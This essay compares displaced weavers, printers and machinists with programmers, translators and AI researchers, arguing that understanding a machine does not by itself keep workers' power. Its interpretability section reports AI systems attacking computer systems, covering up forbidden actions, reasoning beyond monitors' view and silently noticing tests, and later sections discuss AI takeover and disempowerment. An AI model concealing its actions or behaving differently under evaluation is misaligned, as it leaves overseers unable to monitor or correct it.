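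|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | £100 | £1,000 | Between £40 and £100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Nothing | £1,000 | Close to £40, unless they act together |
| 10 or 1,000 | None | Nothing | Nothing | £40, in other work |

If an employer needs 10 skilled workers and only 10 people have the skill, the employer cannot replace any of them and will pay up to £100 to keep each one. If 1,000 people have it, the other 990 can replace anyone who asks for much more than £40. The 1,000 could still stop production if they all refused to work, so they keep some bargaining power, but less than the 10 would have.

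However, it is hard for so many people to act together. Even if they won the full £100 each for the 10 people at work, the total gain would be only £600 a day, or 60p each if shared equally among everyone. People without the job would have little reason to hold out for 60p, especially if they were hungry. The handloom weavers were in a similar position before power looms became common.

If an employer no longer needs a skill, the workers who have it cannot put pressure on the employer by refusing to work, however few they are and however well they organise. Glass blowers were in roughly this position when they faced the Owens bottle machine. Such workers may still have other leverage, such as votes or a contract.

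The workers in every row of the table understand their craft equally well. Taylor's plan worked by making knowledge less scarce. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, he argues that a worker who discovered a better method would almost inevitably keep it secret, to produce and earn more than others. Under his plan, managers would teach the method to everyone. The worker who discovered it would still know it, but would lose the advantage of being the only one who did.

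Chiles (1986) studied firms in north-east England that used numerical control and found that, where managers had not planned ahead, a few key people could end up holding the necessary skills. This made the firm vulnerable, and one company closed as a result. Those people had a great deal of leverage, but only while the firm stayed open.

Record-playback might not have protected machinists for long either. It kept the machinist in charge only for the first copy of each part, so if a shop made 100 copies, the tape could produce the other 99. Unless the shop received many more orders, it would need fewer machinists, and the machinists would have recorded their own replacements, much as some workers do today when AI companies pay them to demonstrate their jobs.

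Employment patterns also suggest that understanding the machines was not enough to give workers power. From the mid-1970s, microprocessors made numerical control cheaper and more flexible. Boustan and colleagues estimated the spread of numerically controlled machine tools in each American metal industry. When their share of an industry's machine tools rose by 10 percentage points, non-union employment fell by about 15 per cent, while union employment showed no clear change. Union and non-union workers presumably understood their machines about equally well. Boustan and colleagues cannot tell whether unions slowed the machines' arrival or bargained for job protection, but either way the members were using leverage.

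### The human computers, and how many could follow

Some workers used their understanding to move to the new work. NASA's Langley laboratory in Virginia employed women, known as computers, who did engineering calculations by hand and with desk calculators. When electronic computers began to take over this work, some of the women learned to program the machines. Dorothy Vaughan, who had led a segregated group of Black women mathematicians, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to colleagues.

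These women already knew how to break an engineering problem into a sequence of calculations, which a programmer also had to do. Few people could program at the time, so the women exchanged a skill that was losing its value for a scarce one. They also needed an employer who would let them use the new machines, and many of the operators at Lynn had no such employer. At Kongsberg, most of the programmers had learned to program while still working as machine operators.

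Such moves can save only as many people as there are new jobs. Because a program can be reused, an employer usually needs fewer programmers than it needed people to do the same work by hand. Growing demand can make up the difference, as it did for many American compositors after the Linotype. But learning to program does not create that demand, and if everyone learns, the skill stops being scarce.

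College enrolment among American metalworkers gives a rough idea of how many retrained. Boustan and colleagues studied men without a college degree whose current or latest job was in metal manufacturing. When the computerised share of an industry's tools rose by 10 percentage points, production employment fell by about 11 per cent, and the share of these men enrolled in higher education rose by 2.5 points (average enrolment was about 5 per cent). The two changes are not directly comparable, because the enrolment figure includes only people studying at a given time, and more would have passed through college over the years. But some of those who enrolled would not have finished or found a better job.

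The new jobs also went largely to other people. The same rise in computerised tools was associated with about 19 per cent more jobs in the industry for college graduates and 14 to 21 per cent fewer for people with no more than a high-school education.

More workers seem to have coped by changing industries. Where local industry was more exposed to the new machines, employment in metal manufacturing fell sharply, but other manufacturing employment rose by nearly as much. These totals do not track individuals, so some of the new jobs may have gone to people who had never worked in metal. A machinist who found work in a plastics factory, for example, kept an income without having to understand computer-controlled tools, but might have had little use for his knowledge of metal cutting.

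## Does understanding AI protect workers today?

Computer-controlled machine tools moved much of the machinist's planning to programmers. AI now writes a growing share of programmers' code, although many programmers know the technology better than almost anyone outside the companies that build it. Translators have worked alongside machines for years, and AI researchers are building systems that may one day replace the researchers themselves. AI companies pay experts in other fields to teach models their jobs. The available studies of these groups cover jobs, earnings and tasks but not knowledge of AI, so occupation and age have to serve as rough guides to what a worker knows about it.

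### What happened to young programmers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks. Software development and customer support are both highly exposed. The paper compares workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. Older workers provide a check, because a slump in demand for software should hurt a 45-year-old programmer as well as a 23-year-old.

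Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a revision in August 2026, with data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

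On the study's simpler measure, the gap has widened by about four points since July 2025, from 15 to 19 per cent. Earlier versions reported gaps of 13 and 16 per cent, but those figures are not directly comparable because they came from a statistical model that allowed for changes at individual firms. The gap is also larger than the actual fall in jobs. ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, described the first version as showing a 6 per cent fall in young people's employment in highly exposed jobs.

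Employers mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed occupations and in others, and base pay showed little sign of adjusting. Total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore found no widespread displacement of workers by AI.

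The figures for software developers alone are similar. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12 per cent.

A better understanding of AI probably doesn't explain why the older developers did better. Many of the younger ones trained while AI coding tools were spreading and probably use them at least as fluently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. A new graduate and a model can both write a standard function, but an employer still needs someone who knows which change will break the rest of the system, and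 a developer with fifteen years' experience may know that.

Data on how people use AI in each occupation gives this idea some support. The AI company Anthropic has classified conversations with its model, Claude, by whether users hand over a task or work through it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. Where users mostly worked with the model, it did not fall in the same way, and experienced workers tended to gain. This resembles Barnett's distinction between machines that still reward a worker's skill and machines that do not, although classifying conversations is a crude way to measure it.

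People who had not yet become developers lost the most. New York's printers had a contract that protected them but did nothing for their sons, and today's senior developers seem to have similar security without a contract. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* warns of a "skill pipeline problem", in which firms that hire few juniors later run short of senior developers. If that happens, the remaining seniors could gain leverage for a time. This forecast would fail if AI learned to do senior work before the shortage arrived.

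### AI, interest rates or over-hiring?

ChatGPT appeared in the same year that American interest rates began to rise steeply. Technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either change could have put young programmers out of work, even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. Each row adjusts for a different characteristic of the occupations.

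| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall in the most exposed occupations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for education cuts the estimate roughly in half. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

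Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, and the market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may have caused that weakness, since it is good at much of what colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests a poor market for graduates is not the whole explanation.

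Over-hiring is harder to rule out for programmers. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so a technology slump cannot explain it in the rest of the economy. But this test excludes most programmers, so it cannot show whether over-hiring hurt them. The growth in older developers' jobs is better evidence against a general slump in software. Even so, a firm with too many staff may stop recruiting, which hurts people looking for their first job most.

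*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also raises an objection about timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that more exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging in some ways, especially during the pandemic, but reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it. They also acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and they do not present their estimates as the effect of AI.

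Other studies have also found the effects concentrated among new entrants. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that total employment in exposed occupations was stable but fell by about 8 per cent among workers under 30. Unemployment among them did not rise, which suggests that fewer young people were entering these occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of American companies that had adopted generative AI. After 2023 these companies hired fewer junior employees, while their senior employment kept growing. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from others, so this study does not establish the cause either.

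AI probably explains some of the fall in young programmers' employment, though how much is still unknown, because the losses are greatest where people hand tasks over to it and the losses continued after interest rates peaked. Whatever the cause, familiarity with AI did not get these young people hired.

### Translators

Translators faced automation long before ChatGPT. Many earn part of their income from post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft, so they know from daily practice what machine translation does well and where it goes wrong.

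This knowledge has not kept up demand for their work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, demand for freelance work in easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent. A general slump would probably have hurt both kinds of work, so AI is a more convincing explanation here than for young programmers. The report also cites a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months.

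In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members. Of the translators who replied, 36 per cent said they had already lost work because of generative AI, 43 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income, and more than three-quarters expected it to reduce their income in future. Members chose whether to answer, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to do so. Freelancers also cannot always tell why a client has stopped sending work.

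Post-editing reuses a translator's skill, as the Linotype reused a compositor's. But a publisher in the 1890s still needed an operator to get a page of type, while a client today can get a usable translation of an email or a product description without hiring anyone. A translator's judgement keeps its value where mistakes could have serious consequences, as in a contract or a medical leaflet, or where style matters, as in a novel. Translators who know exactly why a machine's version is clumsy can charge for that knowledge only if the client cares about the clumsiness.

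### AI researchers

AI researchers are the people most likely to have all three kinds of understanding, at least to some degree. They use AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), know how developers train them, and can see early where the technology is heading.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, estimated that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the second report estimated that in October agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with nobody stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours,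 the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

Better models may not explain all of this improvement, because the mix of tasks changed and researchers may have learned what to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

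Agents that need human help can still have high displacing power, in Barnett's terms, because they can reduce the number of people a company needs. Suppose an engineer who used to write one code change a day now steers agents through ten. Every change would still need a person, but one engineer would produce as much as ten did before.

OpenAI's September report gives a small but direct sign that colleagues are depending less on one another's knowledge. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. The experts on these teams presumably knew as much as before, but their colleagues could now ask an agent. The change doesn't seem to have hurt anyone, since the team that ended its sessions went on to improve other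 systems.

In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the typical respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. This is close to a measure of leverage, because respondents had to weigh colleagues against agents. But the choice was hypothetical, and people may answer more freely when no real colleague will lose a job.

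OpenAI's spending also shows how much it values agents. Typical use in October was worth $2,400 per researcher per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. The real cost to OpenAI is probably lower, and a company may buy its researchers expensive tools because it values the researchers.

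Researchers still do the work that gives them the most bargaining power. In September OpenAI reported that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning was only a tiny share of what agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once. As agents take over the easier tasks, the remaining ones limit how quickly the rest of the work gets done, so a person who can do them may become more valuable.

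A company may need just as many such researchers if cheaper experiments lead it to run many more, as happened with printers when the Linotype made bigger newspapers affordable. But experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI describes as another limit on progress, and a laboratory with none to spare gains little from another researcher with good ideas.

Pay is the clearest evidence that leading researchers have had a lot of leverage. In the summer of 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, about $250 million over four years. Such offers show what companies would pay for scarce knowledge they needed, but very few people received them, and this one came before most of the rise in agents' success rates. They are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher earns or to hiring in late 2026.

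Anthropic's figures suggest that the division of work can change within months. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate is a rough measurement that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI has a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One researcher interviewed for its November report, who is well placed to judge, had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. So far, the reports show that researchers' work has changed, but they don't document any job losses.

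### Experts who train the models

Frederick Taylor wanted managers to collect what tradesmen knew. AI companies now buy such knowledge from bankers, doctors, lawyers and other professionals. An expert writes a realistic task and either a good answer or a list of points a good answer should contain. A model attempts the task many times, the expert or an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model can do the task reliably, the company needs a harder one.

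Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The project aimed to automate work that junior bankers do. A chatbot interviewed applicants, who then took tests on financial statements and modelling. The rate would come to $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year, but contractors cannot count on a full year of work. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, said that month that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average.

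People with more common skills have less security. In September 2025, according to Business Insider, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 generalists who labelled data and graded answers. At the same time, it said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. The generalists knew from experience how people train a chatbot, but xAI could manage without them. Specialists were worth more because few applicants knew finance or medicine.

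Unlike the handloom weavers, expert trainers are paid to help build the machine. Radcliffe, who had learned to weave by hand, helped improve the power loom, but ordinary weavers had no such opportunity. The trainers also know what the machine is for, because the tasks they write describe the work it is meant to take over.

This foresight gives a trainer little power to protect the profession. A banker who refuses the work gives up $150 an hour, and OpenAI can hire another with similar knowledge. If the project succeeds, any loss falls mostly on junior bankers who were never asked, while the trainers keep their fees. Bankers would have to act together to withhold the knowledge, but thousands of former bankers have no union or shared workplace. A specialist with very rare knowledge could demand higher pay, but would have less to sell once the model had learned it.

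### Building a model without knowing why it acts

A weaver could watch a power loom and explain what each part did to the thread. Nobody can explain a large AI model this way, not even its builders, because training produces mechanisms that no one designed, as Amodei points out. Programmers, translators and expert trainers usually know even less than its builders about what happens inside it. They often have a great deal of operating understanding, but much less mechanical understanding than the weavers had.

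Even specialists have become less ambitious about closing this gap. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team once aimed mainly to understand completely how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

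Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The easiest method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, people may therefore understand their behaviour less well unless they find better ways to look inside them.

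*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the recovered numbers are close to the originals, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned it.

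However, the training rewards descriptions for helping to recover the numbers, not directly for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor models but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

Some researchers are much more hopeful about understanding models. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. Many researchers had thought that networks packed unrelated ideas into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes much of this confusion to the design of one early image model and to weak research tools. With ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that model's last layer became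 easy to interpret. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis. Even if people understood each neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons produce a decision together, which is harder.

For now, interpretability researchers have knowledge that AI companies need and few other people have. But AI agents have started to do some of the researchers' work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their translation tool and asked them to investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. They did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

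## What do these cases prove about understanding and power under AI?

The history of displaced craft workers firmly supports one conclusion about understanding and power, which follows from a short argument:

1. Some skilled workers understood the machine that replaced them.
2. Many of these workers lost income or influence once employers no longer needed their labour.
3. If understanding the machine were enough to keep power, they would have kept theirs.
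4. Understanding the machine is therefore not enough to keep power.

A single clear case can refute the claim that understanding is enough, so the weavers and printers need not have been typical, but what they understood matters. The weavers could probably follow what a power loom did to the thread, but few seem to have foreseen their ruin. New York's newspaper printers foresaw computer typesetting and learned to use it, but there is little sign that they could explain the software. No trade demonstrably had all three kinds of understanding, so someone could still argue that complete understanding would have saved them.

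It is hard to see how understanding the machines could have preserved demand for these workers' skills. A weaver with perfect foresight might have escaped poverty by leaving the trade early, but he could not have made mill owners need hand weavers. A printer who mastered the software might have found work as a programmer, but newspapers would still have stopped needing compositors.

In the second premise, "no longer needed" has to include workers whom employers can replace with other people. Most of the fall in weavers' pay came before power looms were common, when manufacturers still needed hand weaving but could easily replace any one weaver with another. The glass blowers fit the premise better, because bottle manufacturers depended on them until the Owens machine arrived.

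### What does not follow

The argument does not show that understanding is unnecessary. Understanding could be like food, which people need to survive but cannot survive on alone. Only examples of people who kept power over something they did not understand would show that understanding is unnecessary. New York's newspaper delivery drivers did not need to understand computers, and most Linotype operators could not repair their machines, but the drivers understood deliveries and the operators knew how to set type. These cases suggest only that workers can sometimes manage without mechanical understanding.

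Understanding the machines did help two unions that still had leverage, because they could tell when and how to use it. The compositors' union asked for sensible terms on the Linotype, and the union at Kongsberg objected to monitoring features.

Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse. Acemoglu and Johnson cite figures showing that the American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821 and became Lancashire's main source of supply. They also point out that slavery intensified in these years. Lancashire's mills depended on enslaved people who had hardly any power, because slave owners punished refusal with violence.

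### Why the cases cannot measure the effect of losing understanding

In all the main cases, the workers understood the machines fairly well, while employers' need for the workers varied. The cases can therefore show that workers' power depends on employers needing them, but not how much it depends on understanding, because no group of workers lacked it.

The table sorts the cases by understanding and leverage.

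| | High leverage | Low leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **High understanding** | American compositors with the Linotype; British mule spinners; machinists at Kongsberg | Handloom weavers; glass blowers facing the Owens machine; compositors after computer typesetting |
| **Low understanding** | Partial cases only, such as newspaper delivery drivers, who did not need to understand computers | Perhaps the attendants on Owens machines, who had little power to lose |

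"High" and "low" are rough labels. The glass blowers understood bottle-making, but there is less evidence about how well they understood the Owens machine. Even so, among the cases with high understanding, workers with leverage fared very differently from those without it. To measure the effect of understanding, we would need to compare groups with equal leverage but different levels of understanding. The delivery drivers and the Linotype operators differ in too many other ways. The machinists at Kongsberg and Lynn are a closer match, but the Norwegians also had a stronger union and better legal rights.

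AI could take people from having high understanding and high leverage to having neither. Suppose we score a group's power from 0 to 10, and that people with both score 10, people with understanding alone score 3, and people with neither score 1. The share of the nine-point drop due to each loss depends on which comes first. If people lose leverage first, their score falls by seven points, then by two more when they lose understanding. If they lose understanding first, that loss could lower their score by one point or by eight, depending on whether people with leverage alone score 9 or 2. We can roughly estimate the gap between the 10 and the 3 from the craft cases, but they provide very little evidence about the score for leverage alone.

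### Is a loom too simple to compare with an economy?

Weavers understood a device, whereas the comprehension account is mainly about whole systems, such as markets and legal codes that AI might run. Someone could understand every part of a power loom and still not understand an economy full of them.

The weavers faced a system of this kind, and they understood some parts of it well and others badly. But many people who kept their power also misunderstood the system. Even David Ricardo did not change his mind about machinery until about 1821. Mill owners and Members of Parliament did not lose their positions for misjudging the economy. New York's printers correctly predicted what computers would do to their trade and still lost it.

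These examples weaken the objection but do not remove it. Misjudging an economy is less serious than being unable to follow it at all, and a person who cannot tell what a system is doing may not know when to object. New York's printers had a small version of this problem when they could no longer see who was breaking the union's rules at a computer terminal. They were still able to understand the work, and they were losing leverage at the same time. Still, of the craft cases, theirs comes closest to showing that workers lost power because they could not follow what was happening.

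### What if nobody understands the machine?

When weavers lost power, other people gained it. Mill owners controlled the looms, and mechanics knew how to build and repair them. With advanced AI, there might be no one who controls the machines or knows how to build and repair them.

Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company, whose managers do not have to drive the trucks but need drivers whose goals fit the company's. A mill owner who could not explain a power loom similarly relied on mechanics who could, and the loom had no goals of its own that might conflict with his. If AI systems also did the mechanics' work, the owner might have no person to ask whether the machinery was still doing what he wanted.

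This objection is largely correct. The craft cases are about power moving from some people to others, so they cannot show what would happen if everyone stopped understanding an important system. They leave open a modest version of the necessity claim, that people can control a system they do not understand only if someone they trust understands it.

But the mechanics' knowledge was useful to a mill owner partly because he could act on it. He owned the looms, could stop them, and could call on the courts and the army to protect them. A researcher who found that an AI system was working against people would need someone with similar authority to switch it off or change it. Understanding AI may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for controlling it.

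### Could a whole population lose its leverage?

The weavers were one displaced group in a society that still needed labour. Their children could work in mills and, later, on the railways or in offices. If AI can do nearly all work, displaced workers will have few other jobs to move into.

Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with the calculator, which did arithmetic, but a person still had to decide which sums were worth doing. AI can increasingly make that decision too.

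Earlier machines, including the power loom, did automate only narrow tasks, but even a narrow machine can ruin a generation of workers if new jobs come too late. Displaced spinners could take up hand weaving, but displaced weavers found few better jobs. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new kinds of work for people did not become widespread until after about 1850. A man who was 30 in 1820 would have been 60 by then.

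*Agent Manufacturing* (2026) gives a reason to think that new jobs may not replace those lost to AI. Mechanisation replaced craft workers but created jobs for machine operators and supervisors. Later automation replaced many operators but created work for engineers, planners and schedulers. AI agents can now take over planning and scheduling, and the paper finds no obvious next layer of work for people to move into. The worry is reasonable, but the lack of an obvious next layer is weak evidence that none will appear, since a weaver in 1820 could hardly have predicted the job of railway clerk.

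Economists disagree about whether some work will always remain for people. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham describes two possibilities modelled by Korinek and Suh. If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, people will still have harder tasks to do as AI improves. If there is a limit, AI will eventually reach it and be able to do every task. Nottingham adds that high wages for the remaining tasks would encourage companies to automate them, much as Allen found with the weavers' high pay and the power loom.

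Even if people continue to earn wages, they may have little leverage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, although it may not always be worth using them. In the simplest version, total output is:

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the available computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. People still earn wages because their work saves computing power that companies can use for something else. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of output, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), falls towards zero as computing power grows.

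By the same formula, a strike by every human worker would reduce output by 10 per cent when *Q* is nine times *H*, but by only 0.1 per cent when *Q* is 999 times *H*, although each worker's wage would be the same in both cases. If human work were essential to production, such a strike would stop nearly everything. People in Restrepo's model could therefore be richer than today and still have almost no power as workers.

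The objection makes the craft cases a poor guide to how much people could lose, but it does not weaken the leverage account. If one trade lost power because employers could manage without it, a population that nobody needed would probably be worse off, because it would have no other employers to turn to and no workers in stronger trades to support it.

### Was the weavers' weakness political?

Most hand weavers could not vote, and until 1824 they could not legally bargain together. *Agent Manufacturing* follows recent historians in interpreting the Luddites' machine-breaking as resistance to a distribution of gains that they had no political means to change. If so, the weavers' poverty was a political failure that a modern democracy could avoid repeating.

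Politics mattered, but weavers' pay kept falling after 1824, and American glass blowers lost their trade even though they had the vote and a strong union. Political rights could have brought the weavers better relief or a tax on power looms, but employers still would not have needed hand weaving.

Votes are also leverage, since politicians need them. The political objection therefore counts against the idea that technology alone decides who has power, but not against the leverage account as a whole. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson warns that workers "lose economic and political bargaining power" as machines become better substitutes for them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that this warning obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. The craft cases don't settle the important question of how well votes protect people who are no longer needed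 as workers.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic states did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Like New York's printers, Norwegians had secured their rights before others could do without their work. But Norway still needs people as workers, soldiers and officials, so we cannot tell from its example whether democracy would survive without that need.

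Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for giving people such a small part in their own future. He expects organised resistance long before people lose all influence, and points to the Luddites and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also suggests that the workers AI threatens may be better able to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals. During its 2023 strike, for instance, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI.

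These are good reasons to doubt that people would remain passive, but resistance does not always work. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Skilled professionals may organise well, but the glass blowers did too, and machines still displaced them. Writers had leverage in 2023 because studios still needed scripts from them. If professionals can win legal protection, it will probably be easier before AI can replace them.

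### From cotton to AI

Acemoglu and Johnson use the history of weaving to reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages will rise whenever output per worker does. Their reasoning depends on the difference between average and marginal productivity. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, or ten each. If a mill then makes 200 pieces with five workers, the average rises to 40. But if every loom already has an operator, a sixth worker would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer good pay to attract one.

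In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, two changes later helped British workers. From around 1850, railways and heavy industry created new tasks that made additional workers more valuable. Workers also gained votes and stronger unions, which helped them claim a share of the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that AI's effect on workers will depend on whether companies use it to replace people or to create new tasks for them, and on who has power, both of which they describe as matters of choice.

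The conclusion is sensible, but the two bottle machines support it more clearly than the weavers do, because the weavers' pay fell mostly for other reasons. Irwin and colleagues write of stagnating wages, but the hand weavers' pay collapsed. Stagnation describes the wages of British workers in general fairly well on the figures Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, though another series is more favourable.

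It is also unclear who could have chosen differently. A mill owner who refused to use power looms would have lost business to competitors, and Ricardo feared that Britain would lose trade to other countries. Machine tools are better evidence that people can choose, because managers at Kongsberg and Lynn organised work on the same types of machine very differently.

The hope that AI will create new tasks for workers is the hardest part of the inference to support. Railways created work because they needed people to run them. New tasks created by AI will help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI can. If AI learns each new task soon after companies invent it, workers will have to rely much more on political power than they did after 1850.

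### What kind of power did the weavers lose?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things, and uses this distinction to describe three ways AI systems might disempower humanity. Domination means having illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means undermining their power to build a good life, for instance by depriving them of food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means leaving humanity with no influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales developed these categories for AI systems that seize power, but they also help describe what happened to displaced workers.

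The weavers mainly suffered incapacitation, since many could no longer keep a family by working. They also experienced some domination, as when the authorities sent strikers to gaol. But employers had little reason to control how a hand weaver spent the day. They controlled the women and children in the mills much more, because they needed those workers.

This complicates the leverage account, because being needed can protect people from neglect but also gives powerful people a reason to control them. Bales makes a similar point about AI. An AI system that could do everything better than people would gain little from forcing them to work, and if they posed no threat, it would have less reason to dominate them. But it would also lose one reason not to harm them, and it could still leave them without land, energy or other resources they need.

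People still ran the economy and the state in all of the craft cases, so none of them disenfranchised humanity. The nearest parallel to disenfranchisement is New York's newspaper printers, who kept their wages for life but lost nearly all their influence over how newspapers were made. A population could similarly live comfortably on AI-generated wealth while having no say in what happened next. The printers may be a better model for that future than the impoverished weavers.

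The weavers' loss was also less lasting than the worst outcomes feared from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that humanity would be permanently disempowered only if it lost both its influence and any realistic way to restore it. Many weavers never recovered, but British workers as a class later won higher pay, unions and the vote, partly because the economy still needed them.

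### How the two losses could reinforce each other

The craft cases fit the view that leverage and understanding both matter, but at different times. While people are still needed, understanding helps them see what is coming and bargain for lasting protection. Once they are no longer needed, it helps much less, because they have little to bargain with. If they later lose their understanding too, they may not know what has gone wrong or how to fix it, even if they get another chance to act.

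*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI systems working alone. If that is roughly right, companies will still need people during the first period, but those who work without AI will already find it harder to compete. People in the teams may also come to rely on the AI's judgment, so their work reflects their own values less and less. As AI systems then replace the teams, people will have fewer ways to influence the organisations they used to work for.

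*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people's loss of power to AI could become hard to reverse. Institutions come to treat human judgment as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. With less practice, people get worse at making those decisions, until they can no longer challenge the AI's. In this scenario, people lose understanding partly because they are no longer needed, and that loss then keeps them from regaining power.

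This combined account explains why foresight helped New York's printers, who still had a veto to bargain with, more than it helped the glass blowers. It also implies that people should use their leverage early. But it draws on the same cases it explains, so it needs to make predictions that could prove wrong.

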